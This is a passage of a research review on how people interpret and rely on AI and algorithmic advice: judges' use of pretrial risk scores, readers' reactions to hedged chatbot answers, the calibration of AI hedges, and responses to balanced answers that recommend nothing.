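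The participants who switched became slightly more confident, by 0.24 points on the seven-point scale. Those who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points, much less than people gained from agreement, which is better evidence of confirmation bias. But these participants chose to keep their diagnosis, perhaps because they trusted the AI less or felt surer of the case. If so, a small loss of confidence could be reasonable. To separate confirmation bias from automation bias, a researcher would need to know how reliable each participant thought the AI was and whether it was right. The cases had no correct answers to score against, so a change of diagnosis could have reflected either excessive trust or good judgement.

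### Kentucky's judges

Real judges make decisions with far more at stake, and court records cover thousands of those decisions. Kentucky has used some form of algorithm in pretrial release decisions since the 1970s, and made one compulsory in 2011 to reduce its jail population. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson that compared detention before and after that change. Judges released more people at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Among defendants with similarly low scores, judges tended to follow the score for white defendants and overrule it for Black defendants. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which covers research in Kentucky and Virginia, reports that many judges ignored the recommendations that came with the scores.

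Later work on the same reform suggests that this apparent selective adherence has a more complicated explanation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a change made in June 2011. Judges already received a risk score for each defendant. From that month, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail (a payment in return for release) whenever the score was low or moderate. The scoring method stayed the same, and defendants with high scores got no such recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group.

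The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about half, even though it gave judges no new information about risk. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that created it. A director might cite an AI's approval to the board for the same reason, without having become more confident about March.

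Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it. Individual judges treating the two groups differently explained less of the gap.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One judge sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and follows the lenient recommendation for 80 per cent of each group. Another sees 50 of each, and follows it for 40 per cent of each group. Overall, the two judges follow it for 66 per cent of white defendants and 47 per cent of Black ones, although neither takes race into account. The disparity is just as real for the defendants, but a researcher who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that judges trusted the advice more when it favoured a white defendant.

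Judges may still consider race when deciding whether to follow the recommendations in general. Albright suggests that recommendations may seem to offer less political protection in places with more racially mixed populations.

### When overriding a score helps

Overriding advice is sometimes the right decision. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts and watched hearings in one. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, detained a defendant with a low score because the case involved a gun with an extended magazine. The tool did not count weapons, so Garcia was using information missing from the score. Garcia also dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine because the score rested on a long criminal history.

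Judges can also override scores for poor reasons. Esthappan cites a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that judges were more likely to depart from the scores and impose harsher conditions after a prominent event, such as when someone a local court had released was arrested for a violent crime. Such an arrest is very weak evidence about an unrelated defendant. Laypeople did not usually improve on the score either. In Green and Chen's 2018 experiment, 24 per cent of the participants who saw the tool's predictions were more accurate than the tool, and 64 per cent were less accurate.

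Researchers can use court records to check only some overrides. If a judge releases someone despite a high score, the records will later show whether that person missed court or was arrested again, but if a judge detains someone despite a low score, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Green and Chen avoided this problem by using only defendants who had been released, but this excluded the people whom judges had considered too dangerous to release.

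### What judges say in court and in interviews

Court records also reveal little about a judge's reasons. In most of the hearings that Esthappan watched, judges began by announcing that their decisions were "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". When they departed from an inconvenient score, they said they were doing so "despite the" score and added a brief moral assessment of the case. In a transcript, the judge would therefore appear to have considered the score each time.

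In interviews, the judges' accounts were less clear-cut. Judge Hall admitted that "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" for a decision that a victim opposes. Judge Brown found the score most useful when there was no time to read the file. Judge Miller advised following the tool when the judge was already going to release the defendant without bail, and otherwise treating it as a guide from which the judge may sometimes depart. Miller's rule comes close to selective adherence, since the judge's prior inclination determines how much the score counts. Hall's admission is different, because a judge can make a decision for other reasons and cite the score only in public.

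Judges may also follow risk scores they don't agree with. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan describes, 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, but 79 per cent said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Someone who saw only the decisions would overestimate how much the judges agreed with the scores.

A match between score and decision can even arise before the judge sees the score. Esthappan cites research in which court officers adjusted the information they entered until the tool gave a result closer to their own assessment. The decision would then appear to agree with an independent tool, although an officer's opinion had shaped the score.

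The interviews may not reveal why judges followed a score, because the judges may not know their reasons or may not admit to ones that sound improper. The 27 judges interviewed made up 44 per cent of those assigned to pretrial hearings in the four courts, and the rest may use scores differently.

Experiments in real courts can fill part of the gap. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) develops methods for measuring how algorithmic recommendations affect people's decisions, and applies them to the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score. If researchers randomly choose which cases come with a score, they can measure how much it changes judges' decisions. To find out whether judges follow the score more when it suits them, researchers would also need to record each judge's intended decision before showing the score, much as Green and Chen had some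 participants write down an estimate first.

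## Do people misread hedged AI answers?

Chatbots usually answer in sentences instead of scores, and a hedged sentence might leave a reader unsure which side the AI is on. The most useful evidence on misreading comes from an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who asked participants after every answer which side the AI had taken.

### The same answer in three tones

Each of the 304 participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. The claims came from a collection based on real search queries, and the opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post views for others to dispute. For a claim about the 2016 Summer Olympics, the AI wrote "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil" and cited an encyclopedia. It did not say whether the claim was true, so participants had to work that out from the answer. The AI was always right about the facts, though participants did not know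 this. On opinions, it took the participant's side half the time.

A language model wrote each answer in three tones without changing the content. The neutral version used the model's ordinary style, without hedges or strong assertions. The hedged version added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "It is not clear", and the confident version added phrases such as "Undoubtedly". Wu and colleagues also varied the amount of detail. Some answers gave one fact and one source, and others gave several of each, with statistics.

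A belief switch means that a participant's second rating of a claim, on the scale from 0 to 100, was on the other side of 50 from the first. Belief shift measures smaller changes too:

belief shift = AI's side × (second rating − first rating)

The AI's side is +1 if it supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Someone who goes from 70 to 55 after the AI opposes a claim has a belief shift of +15 but has not switched. If the AI had supported the claim, the same change would be a shift of −15, away from the AI's side.

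### How often people got the side wrong

Participants named the wrong side in 712 of 7,296 trials, or 9.8 per cent. The table breaks this down by tone.

| Tone of the answer | Named the wrong side | Moved against the AI's actual side | Average belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.1% | 22.7%* | 10.6 |
| Neutral | 9.0% | 17.6%* | 15.6 |
| Confident | 10.2% | 17.5%* | 13.2 |

*This is calculated from the paper's counts, with 2,432 trials for each tone. The paper's text gives 45.1 per cent for confident answers, which does not match those counts.

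People misread hedged answers about as often as confident ones. The hedge in "I'm not sure, but it might be Rio" does not hide the answer. The errors probably have other causes, such as careless reading or failing to connect the AI's answer to the claim.

Misreading was slightly more common among people whose initial views were weak. If people were misreading the answers to fit their opinions, those with strong opinions should have done so most often. People with weak views may have known less about the topic, which would make the answers harder to interpret.

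Wu and colleagues do not report whether the errors leaned towards people's own views, as they would if people read selectively. But they classify all belief changes twice, once by the side the AI actually took and once by the side participants thought it took. Under the second method, the share of trials classified as people growing surer of a view the AI shared is 3.9 percentage points higher, and the share classified as people softening or dropping a view it opposed is 3.2 points higher.

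The AI actually disagreed with participants in only about 43 per cent of trials, so there were fewer chances to mistake disagreement for agreement. Allowing for this, people seem to have misread and acted on roughly 9 per cent of the answers that disagreed with them and 6 per cent of those that agreed. This is only weak evidence of selective reading. The figures are net changes, not counts of errors, and they leave out people who misread an answer without changing their rating. Participants also named the AI's side on the same page as their second rating, so some may have made the two answers match. The data accompany the paper, so a researcher could count the errors in each direction.

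The overall error rate may also be a little too low, because Wu and colleagues excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. The AI was always right about those claims, so these people had probably misread or rejected its answers unusually often.

More importantly, every answer in the experiment took a side. The March answer has no equivalent of "Rio", so the 9.8 per cent figure can't be applied to it or to answers that recommend nothing.

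### Moving away from the AI

People usually moved towards the AI's position. The share of ratings on the AI's side rose from 63 to 80 per cent for factual claims and from 50 to 65 per cent for opinions. But in 19.3 per cent of trials, people moved away from the side the AI actually took.

Some of the people who moved against the AI's advice thought they were following it. When Wu and colleagues instead counted moves against the side that participants believed the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12.2 per cent. People who named the wrong side moved against the AI's actual position 75 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for people who named the right one.

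However, misreading does not explain why such moves were most common after hedged answers. There were 124 more of them after hedged answers than after neutral ones, but only 28 more misreadings. If misreading had the same effect in every tone, the 28 extra misreadings would account for about 17 of the 124 extra moves. Most of the extra moves must have come from people who knew which side the AI's answer supported.

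Wu and colleagues suggest that the hedges made these people trust the AI less. Many may instead have been following the AI quite closely. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that a claim is true, and the AI agrees but says it is not sure. If that person drops to 80 per cent, they have taken the AI's doubt seriously, but the formula counts this as a move against the AI because it uses only which side the AI took. Consistent with this explanation, people rarely switched from agreeing with the AI to opposing it.

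### Hedges make advice weaker

In this experiment, hedging most clearly reduced the AI's influence. People shifted their beliefs about a third less after hedged answers than after neutral ones, and their odds of switching beliefs were roughly half as high. Sounding very confident did not help the AI change people's minds. Confident answers shifted beliefs somewhat more than hedged ones on average, but did not produce clearly more switches.

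A hedge can therefore help people keep their initial leaning even when they read the hedge correctly. A director who leans towards March has less reason to switch to June if the AI recommends June tentatively than if it does so firmly. This is selective only if hedging weakens unwelcome advice more than welcome advice, and Wu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Research on human advisors suggests that people's reaction to a hedge depends on its type. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 people for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between advisors. They thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another.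 According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was "probably", which participants disliked when an otherwise confident advisor added it.

Expressing uncertainty can even make advice more persuasive. In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between their own forecast and an advisor's. In all but one of the studies, people chose the advisor's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. An advisor who says "between 40 and 60" seems to know something about the uncertainty, while one who says "I'm not sure" may just seem poorly informed.

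Chatbots have often used the less popular kind of hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found "I'm not sure" among the phrases that chat models commonly used to weaken their answers. It also tested how often people would rely on a trivia answer, instead of looking it up, after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
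| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages go up in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that people can respond very strongly to a hedge when it opens a short answer that they can easily look up.

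### When hedging helps people decide

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges improve people's decisions as well as reduce their reliance on AI. They asked 404 people to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

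People who saw the first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to people accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

The researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped by making people more careful, which is useful when an AI is wrong half the time and people can check other sources. The same caution could do harm if the AI were right 95 per cent of the time.

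A newer experiment shows that more information about an AI's uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram that scored each argument for and against the answer. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red.

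People who saw the highlighted words agreed with the AI in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for people who saw no scores. This difference only just reached statistical significance. The whole-answer score and the diagram did not change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers.

The diagram also discouraged people from checking. Those who saw it opened the AI's links in 32 per cent of cases and searched the web in 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent for people who saw no scores. One participant said there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information. People apparently treated the AI's stated uncertainty as a substitute for checking other sources.

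None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. It is also hard to say how much the level of detail mattered, because each group saw a different kind of picture and the scores came from different methods. A bar for each sentence might have had a different effect.

### Advice that implies its answer

A reader who has to work out what the AI recommends can more easily get it wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this kind of advice with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each first answer, they saw advice from an AI and answered again.

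Some participants saw a direct recommendation with an explanation, while others saw implied advice. On the logic questions, the implied advice gave reasons for one option without naming it. For the jars, it set out the calculation but left the final sum to the participants. The researchers varied the quality of the advice and analysed only cases in which it differed from the participant's first answer.

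| Response to the advice | Direct | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed correct advice | 66% | 58%* |
| Logic: resisted wrong advice | 44% | 63% |
| Jars: moved towards advice that was better than their own estimate | 91% | 67% |
| Jars: did not move towards advice that was no better | 15% | 43% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from direct advice.

People followed implied advice less, whether it was good or bad. On the logic questions this mostly helped them, because they resisted more wrong advice without clearly losing much of the benefit of correct advice. On the jars they also ignored much useful advice. They took much longer over implied advice in both tasks, and nearly twice as long on the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer.

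Bo and colleagues think some participants did not consider the last step worth the effort. But people may also have done the sum and got a different number. After implied advice, more of the estimates moved away from the AI's intended figure or went past it, as would be expected if people were following numbers the AI never meant. On the logic questions, someone who misidentified the option the AI favoured and switched to the wrong one would count as having resisted the advice.

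The researchers did not ask participants what they thought the AI recommended, so they cannot tell whether people misread the advice, distrusted it, or made little effort to understand it. If many people misread it, the apparent benefit of resisting bad advice would partly be luck. The experiment still shows that people stay closer to their own answer when they have to work out what the AI recommends, even on questions about chickpeas, where they have no reason to prefer one answer.

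Few studies have examined whether people misread hedged AI answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to AI errors and distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies it compares measured reliance, and few directly measured doubt or checking. Understanding the answer is a separate step that comes before all three.

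### Can readers trust the hedges?

People are right to discount hedged answers only if the AI hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Researchers call an AI's wording calibrated if, for example, answers that sound 80 per cent certain are right about 80 per cent of the time. To measure this, they group answers by how confident they sound and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

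In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of how confident thousands of AI-written sentences sounded. They used the ratings to train a small program that converts hedges into confidence scores, then tested models on three sets of factual questions. For GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the average gap between how confident its answers sounded and how often they were right was 48 points on the hardest set and between 25 and 30 on the other two. Instructing the model to hedge when it was unsure reduced the gap to 34 points on the hardest set and to 21 and 23 on the others.

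Even then, how confident an answer sounded was a poor guide to whether it was right. Tao and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer sounded more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. On one of the easier sets, GPT-5 mini scored 54 per cent with its normal wording and 60 per cent when told to hedge. Readers would have gained little by trusting its confident answers and doubting its hedged ones.

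If a model uses hedges consistently in its own way, readers could learn what they mean. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated each model's real confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted the original. They then calculated the average confidence that went with each hedge.

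A reader who learned these averages for GPT-5 on one set of questions would misjudge the model's confidence in a sentence by an average of 11 points on similar questions and 26 points on a different kind of question. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were only 8 and 12 points, but its hedges were not very informative because they all went with nearly the same level of confidence.

Most models' hedges ranked in a fairly similar order across different sets of questions. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan compared only the hedges with each other, the rankings were much less consistent for most of the models they highlight. Readers can therefore learn something from whether an AI hedged, but much less from whether it used "perhaps" or "I think".

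Models also have trouble putting uncertainty into words when they don't need to judge their own confidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods and cancer. They asked the models to describe each forecast's probability with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and its uncertainty with a phrase from a second list. The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but they sometimes described a higher probability with a weaker phrase. They did even worse at describing uncertainty.

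Giving the models the exact figures did not solve the problem, which suggests that the difficulty is in choosing the words. Most of the models were small, so the results may apply less to the best current systems, but Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also included the much larger GPT-5.4.

The director may therefore not learn how to read an AI's hedges by using it. A director who has learned what "possible" means in its answers about budgets may be badly wrong about what it means in its answers about signals.

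### What users do in real conversations

Unlike the people in these experiments, chatbot users can ask the AI what it meant. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how users reply in two large collections of English conversations recorded up to 2025. A language model sorted about 369,000 replies to checkable claims or recommendations from the AI into three types: checking (asking for evidence or confirmation), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction), and accepting (simply carrying on).

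Users checked or challenged 29 per cent of the answers, and were slightly more likely to do so when an answer contained uncertain wording. Compared with similar answers without such wording, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10 per cent higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4 per cent higher. For example, if 10 users checked for every 70 who accepted when the wording was not uncertain, 11 would check for every 70 who accepted when it was.

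In conversations that began as requests for technical help, uncertain wording was associated with 8 per cent more checking and 14 per cent less challenging, relative to accepting. Someone fixing a computer who reads "it might be the driver" may ask another question, but has little reason to argue.

These effects are far smaller than the difference between 4 and 96 per cent in the trivia experiment, perhaps partly because a "might" in the middle of a long answer is much easier to miss than "I'm not sure" at the start of a short one. The two studies also measure different things, since users who continue a conversation may not believe the answer, or may check it elsewhere. Models may also hedge more on difficult questions, which users might have checked anyway, so the association does not prove that the hedges caused the checking.

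Users who wanted to check an answer often had little information to help them. About 32 per cent of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3 per cent of the saved answers included a web address. Users questioned at least 71 per cent of the answers in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, but many other conversations contained little visible questioning.

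The conversations cannot show how many users misread a hedge. If the director asks the AI to draft the announcement, Biswas and Lin would count that as accepting, whether the director took "possible" as approval or understood the warning and decided to go ahead anyway.

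## How do people take a balanced, calm answer that recommends nothing?

Most hedged answers still favour one side, but an AI could instead write one paragraph on why March could work and one on why it might not, both in the same even tone, and make no recommendation. Psychologists have found evidence for two opposite reactions to balanced material. People may read it as support for their own side and become more certain, or they may see it as biased against them.

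Either reaction could leave the director committed to March. A director who thinks the answer supports the date will tell the board that the AI backs it, while one who thinks the answer opposes the date will tell the board to ignore the AI.

### Finding support in mixed evidence

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) provides the best-known evidence that people find support for their views in mixed material. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one which found that the death penalty deterred murder and one which found that it did not.

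For each study, students first read a card with the result and rated how much it had changed their views. They then read about the study's methods, along with criticisms and replies. After that they rated how well done and how convincing the study was, wrote a short explanation, and rated the change in their views again. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduce the results:

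| Average rating, from −8 to +8 | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study that found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study that found none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters murder | +1.4 | −1.8 |

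Each group thought more highly of the study that agreed with it. Lord and colleagues call this biased assimilation, in which people accept welcome evidence at face value and look for faults in the rest. The students knew what each study had found, so this is closer to selective weighting than to selective reading.

The criticisms seem to have helped supporters of the death penalty discount the study that found no deterrence. After reading only its result, they said it had made them 0.7 points less favourable to the death penalty, but once they had read the details and criticisms, they said it had made them 0.7 points more favourable. A balanced AI answer often qualifies each argument, which gives readers similar grounds for discounting the ones they dislike. But the pattern may not be reliable. When Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online in 2014, supporters hardly changed their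 views after reading the unwelcome result alone.

### Did their views really change?

The students reported their own change of view, which people may not do accurately. A supporter of the death penalty who found one study much stronger than the other might express that by claiming to have moved, while holding the same view as before. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies of the effect. They found substantial biased assimilation, and people reported moving apart on the death penalty, especially those with extreme views. Researchers can instead measure change by asking for people's views before and after and subtracting. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that did this had found the two sides moving apart.

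Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes people's views more extreme, but not often. They also distinguished between people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one and people who start neutral and settle on a moderate view. The second group has only formed an opinion, but a measure of how far opinions have spread would count them as polarising. The later experiment by Fryer and colleagues also found only mixed support for the idea that views move apart.

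The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group, because every student read the same mixture of studies. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned people to read different combinations of studies for and against deterrence. The results for the 118 people who read one of each closely matched the original ones. Supporters said they had become 2.6 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 3.1 points less favourable.

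Comparing the randomly assigned groups, however, showed that among people with moderate initial views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about 0.24. Reading one of each would leave such a person roughly where they began. Among people with extreme views, studies that found no deterrence lowered belief in it by about 0.31 points, while studies that found deterrence had no clear effect. Guess and Coppock accept that some individuals may have moved against the evidence, since an average can hide them.

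People who read mixed evidence therefore tend to find their own side's case stronger, but their views usually do not become more extreme. The director would probably remember the paragraph in favour of March as the stronger one and remain about as confident in that date as before. That is a smaller error than treating the whole answer as new support for March, but the board may still hear that the AI made a good case for the date.

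### Seeing the same text as hostile

Two of the researchers behind the 1979 study later found what looks like the opposite reaction. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. Of these, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed. They all watched the same programmes, mostly in mixed groups.

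| Students' judgements of the programmes | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the news favoured the other, which researchers now call the hostile media effect. The two groups still disagreed about bias after Vallone and colleagues statistically adjusted for what each student thought the programmes had contained, so part of the disagreement was about what a fair report would include. Someone who believes that one side is almost entirely to blame will think a report that divides the blame is unfair, even if they understand it perfectly.

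The groups also disagreed about the content itself, as the percentages in the table show. Readers who make this kind of mistake see the content as less favourable to their own side than it is. A director who supported the plan and read the AI's balanced answer this way would notice the paragraph about signal failures more than the one in favour of March, then conclude that the AI was against the plan.

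Nobody checked the programmes independently, so they may not have been balanced. Neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group on every measure. This could mean that the coverage was somewhat unfavourable to Israel, or that neutral Americans leaned towards Israel more than they realised. Neutral students who knew more about the conflict gave ratings about midway between the two sides.

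Vallone and colleagues argue that biased assimilation can lead to the hostile media effect. People who have spent years accepting evidence for their side and finding fault with the rest will believe that nearly all the good evidence supports them, so a report that gives both sides equal space looks slanted. Consistent with this, partisans who rated their own knowledge more highly saw more bias against their side.

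### When each reaction appears

People seem to need strong feelings before they see a balanced text as hostile. Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 voters three days before the 1980 US presidential election, and 66 per cent thought the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89 per cent thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of both candidates to rate specific articles and found no general tendency to see them as hostile. Few of these supporters felt strongly about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the campaign.

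How people read a text also depends on the audience they think it will reach. Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, gave people on both sides of the dispute over genetically modified food the same information, presented as either a news story or a student's essay. Each side found the news story biased against them. That reaction disappeared with the essay, and there were some signs of biased assimilation instead. Gunther and Schmitt suggest that people become wary when they think a text will reach, and perhaps mislead, a large audience.

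An AI's answer resembles both formats in some ways. The director reads it alone, as one might a student's essay, and by this reasoning would be inclined to find support in it. The head of operations, who sees the same answer in a paper for the whole board, may worry about its effect on others and find it slanted. But users may also think of a chatbot as a mass medium, because it talks to millions of people. The experiment was done too early to test how users see chatbots.

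### How both sides rate balanced answers from AI

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. Five AI models answered each question as they normally would. One of them, GPT 5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

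The study defines neutrality by people's reactions instead of by the text. An answer qualifies for consideration only if no other answer wins more approval from one side without losing any from the other. Among those that qualify, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap:

gap = | approval from side A − approval from side B |

The qualifying condition is needed because two sides can be equally unhappy. If both dislike a refusal to answer, the gap between them is zero, but an answer they both like is better.

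Participants stated their own position on an issue, read one answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". In the table, 0 means strong disagreement, 0.5 means neither agreement nor disagreement, and 0.75 means agreement.

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
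|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, normal answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, normal answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, normal answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, normal answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, normal answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer was the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues. People approved of it slightly less than of an answer that took their side, and thought it about as fair. They strongly disliked 4 per cent of balanced answers, compared with 14 per cent of one-sided ones. These results don't fit a strong hostile media effect, but few of the participants may have been as committed as the members of pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student groups whom Vallone and colleagues recruited.

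On some issues, people approved of the balanced answer less than one that took their side. Approval was 26 per cent lower among people who think abortion should be illegal, and 14 per cent lower among people who want to move some police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute this to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

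Equal approval does not show that people understood the answer the same way. A supporter and an opponent of gun control may both approve of a balanced answer because each recognises that it takes no side, or because each thinks it proves them right. Participants gave their position only before reading the answer, so the study cannot measure whether their views changed. They were also not asked which decision the answer supported. Their ratings of its fairness, bias and other qualities rose and fell together, which suggests that the ratings all mostly measured how much participants liked the answer.

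The study's public data may still contain evidence of selective reading. Participants also wrote comments on what they liked or disliked, so a researcher could check whether people on opposite sides describe the same balanced answer as favouring different conclusions.

### When people expect the AI to be biased

Users outside such a study usually know which AI they are consulting, and may have heard that it is politically biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of warning people about such bias, using a sample of 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. They discussed it for three rounds with a version of ChatGPT instructed to change their mind while staying truthful.

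Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party's sources. The strongest warning also included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants without a warning moved an average of 1.20 points away from their belief. Those who received the strongest warning moved 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent.

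People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison see as a sign of motivated reasoning. But it can also be sensible to give a source less weight and question it harder after learning that it may be biased. Even the warned participants moved a fair distance towards ChatGPT's position.

ChatGPT produced arguments for one side throughout, so the experiment does not show how people would treat a balanced answer from an AI they distrust. They might dismiss it, or they might take it as partial support for their side because they would expect an AI biased against them to produce something harsher. Similarly, a director who thinks the AI is always too cautious could reasonably find a balanced answer encouraging, provided the AI does tend to be too cautious.

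### Chatbots that offer several viewpoints

Even people who distrust the mainstream media may welcome balance from a chatbot. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, built a chatbot that offered eight news articles about climate change. Four took the mainstream scientific view, and four opposed it or described climate change as a plot. The main study's 177 American participants had scored either very high or very low on a general measure of belief in conspiracy theories. They chose at least four articles, read short summaries and rated the chatbot.

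The high scorers rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.4 among the low scorers, and were also keener to use it again. The researchers had expected the high scorers to trust it less. A second study of only 58 people, selected by their belief in conspiracy theories about climate change, found a similar difference.

It is unclear how much of this trust came from balance, because nobody used a one-sided chatbot for comparison. People who readily agree with survey statements would also score high on both conspiracy beliefs and trust. The ratings do not show what participants took from the articles or whether it changed their minds.

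Reading times are not clear evidence of selective attention in this study. In *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, a press report on the research, Dolan (2026) says that people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent less time on mainstream summaries than on alternative ones. The paper instead compares people who scored high on conspiracy belief with those who scored low. High scorers spent less time than low scorers on three of the four mainstream summaries, but also on one of the alternative ones. They were younger on average, so they may have read faster. The two groups also did not differ in whether they thought humans had caused global warming, so perhaps neither found the mainstream articles unwelcome.

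Dubey and colleagues suggest that people with conspiracy beliefs liked the chatbot because it gave space to views that they feel the media ignore. Equal space is itself encouraging to someone with a fringe view. Shreya Dubey told Dolan that this creates a risk of false equivalence, in which readers think two positions have similar support because they get similar treatment. The same could happen with the rail line. If nine out of ten engineers think March is impossible, an answer with one paragraph on each side makes the date look far more plausible than it is, and a director can read that answer correctly and still be encouraged by it.

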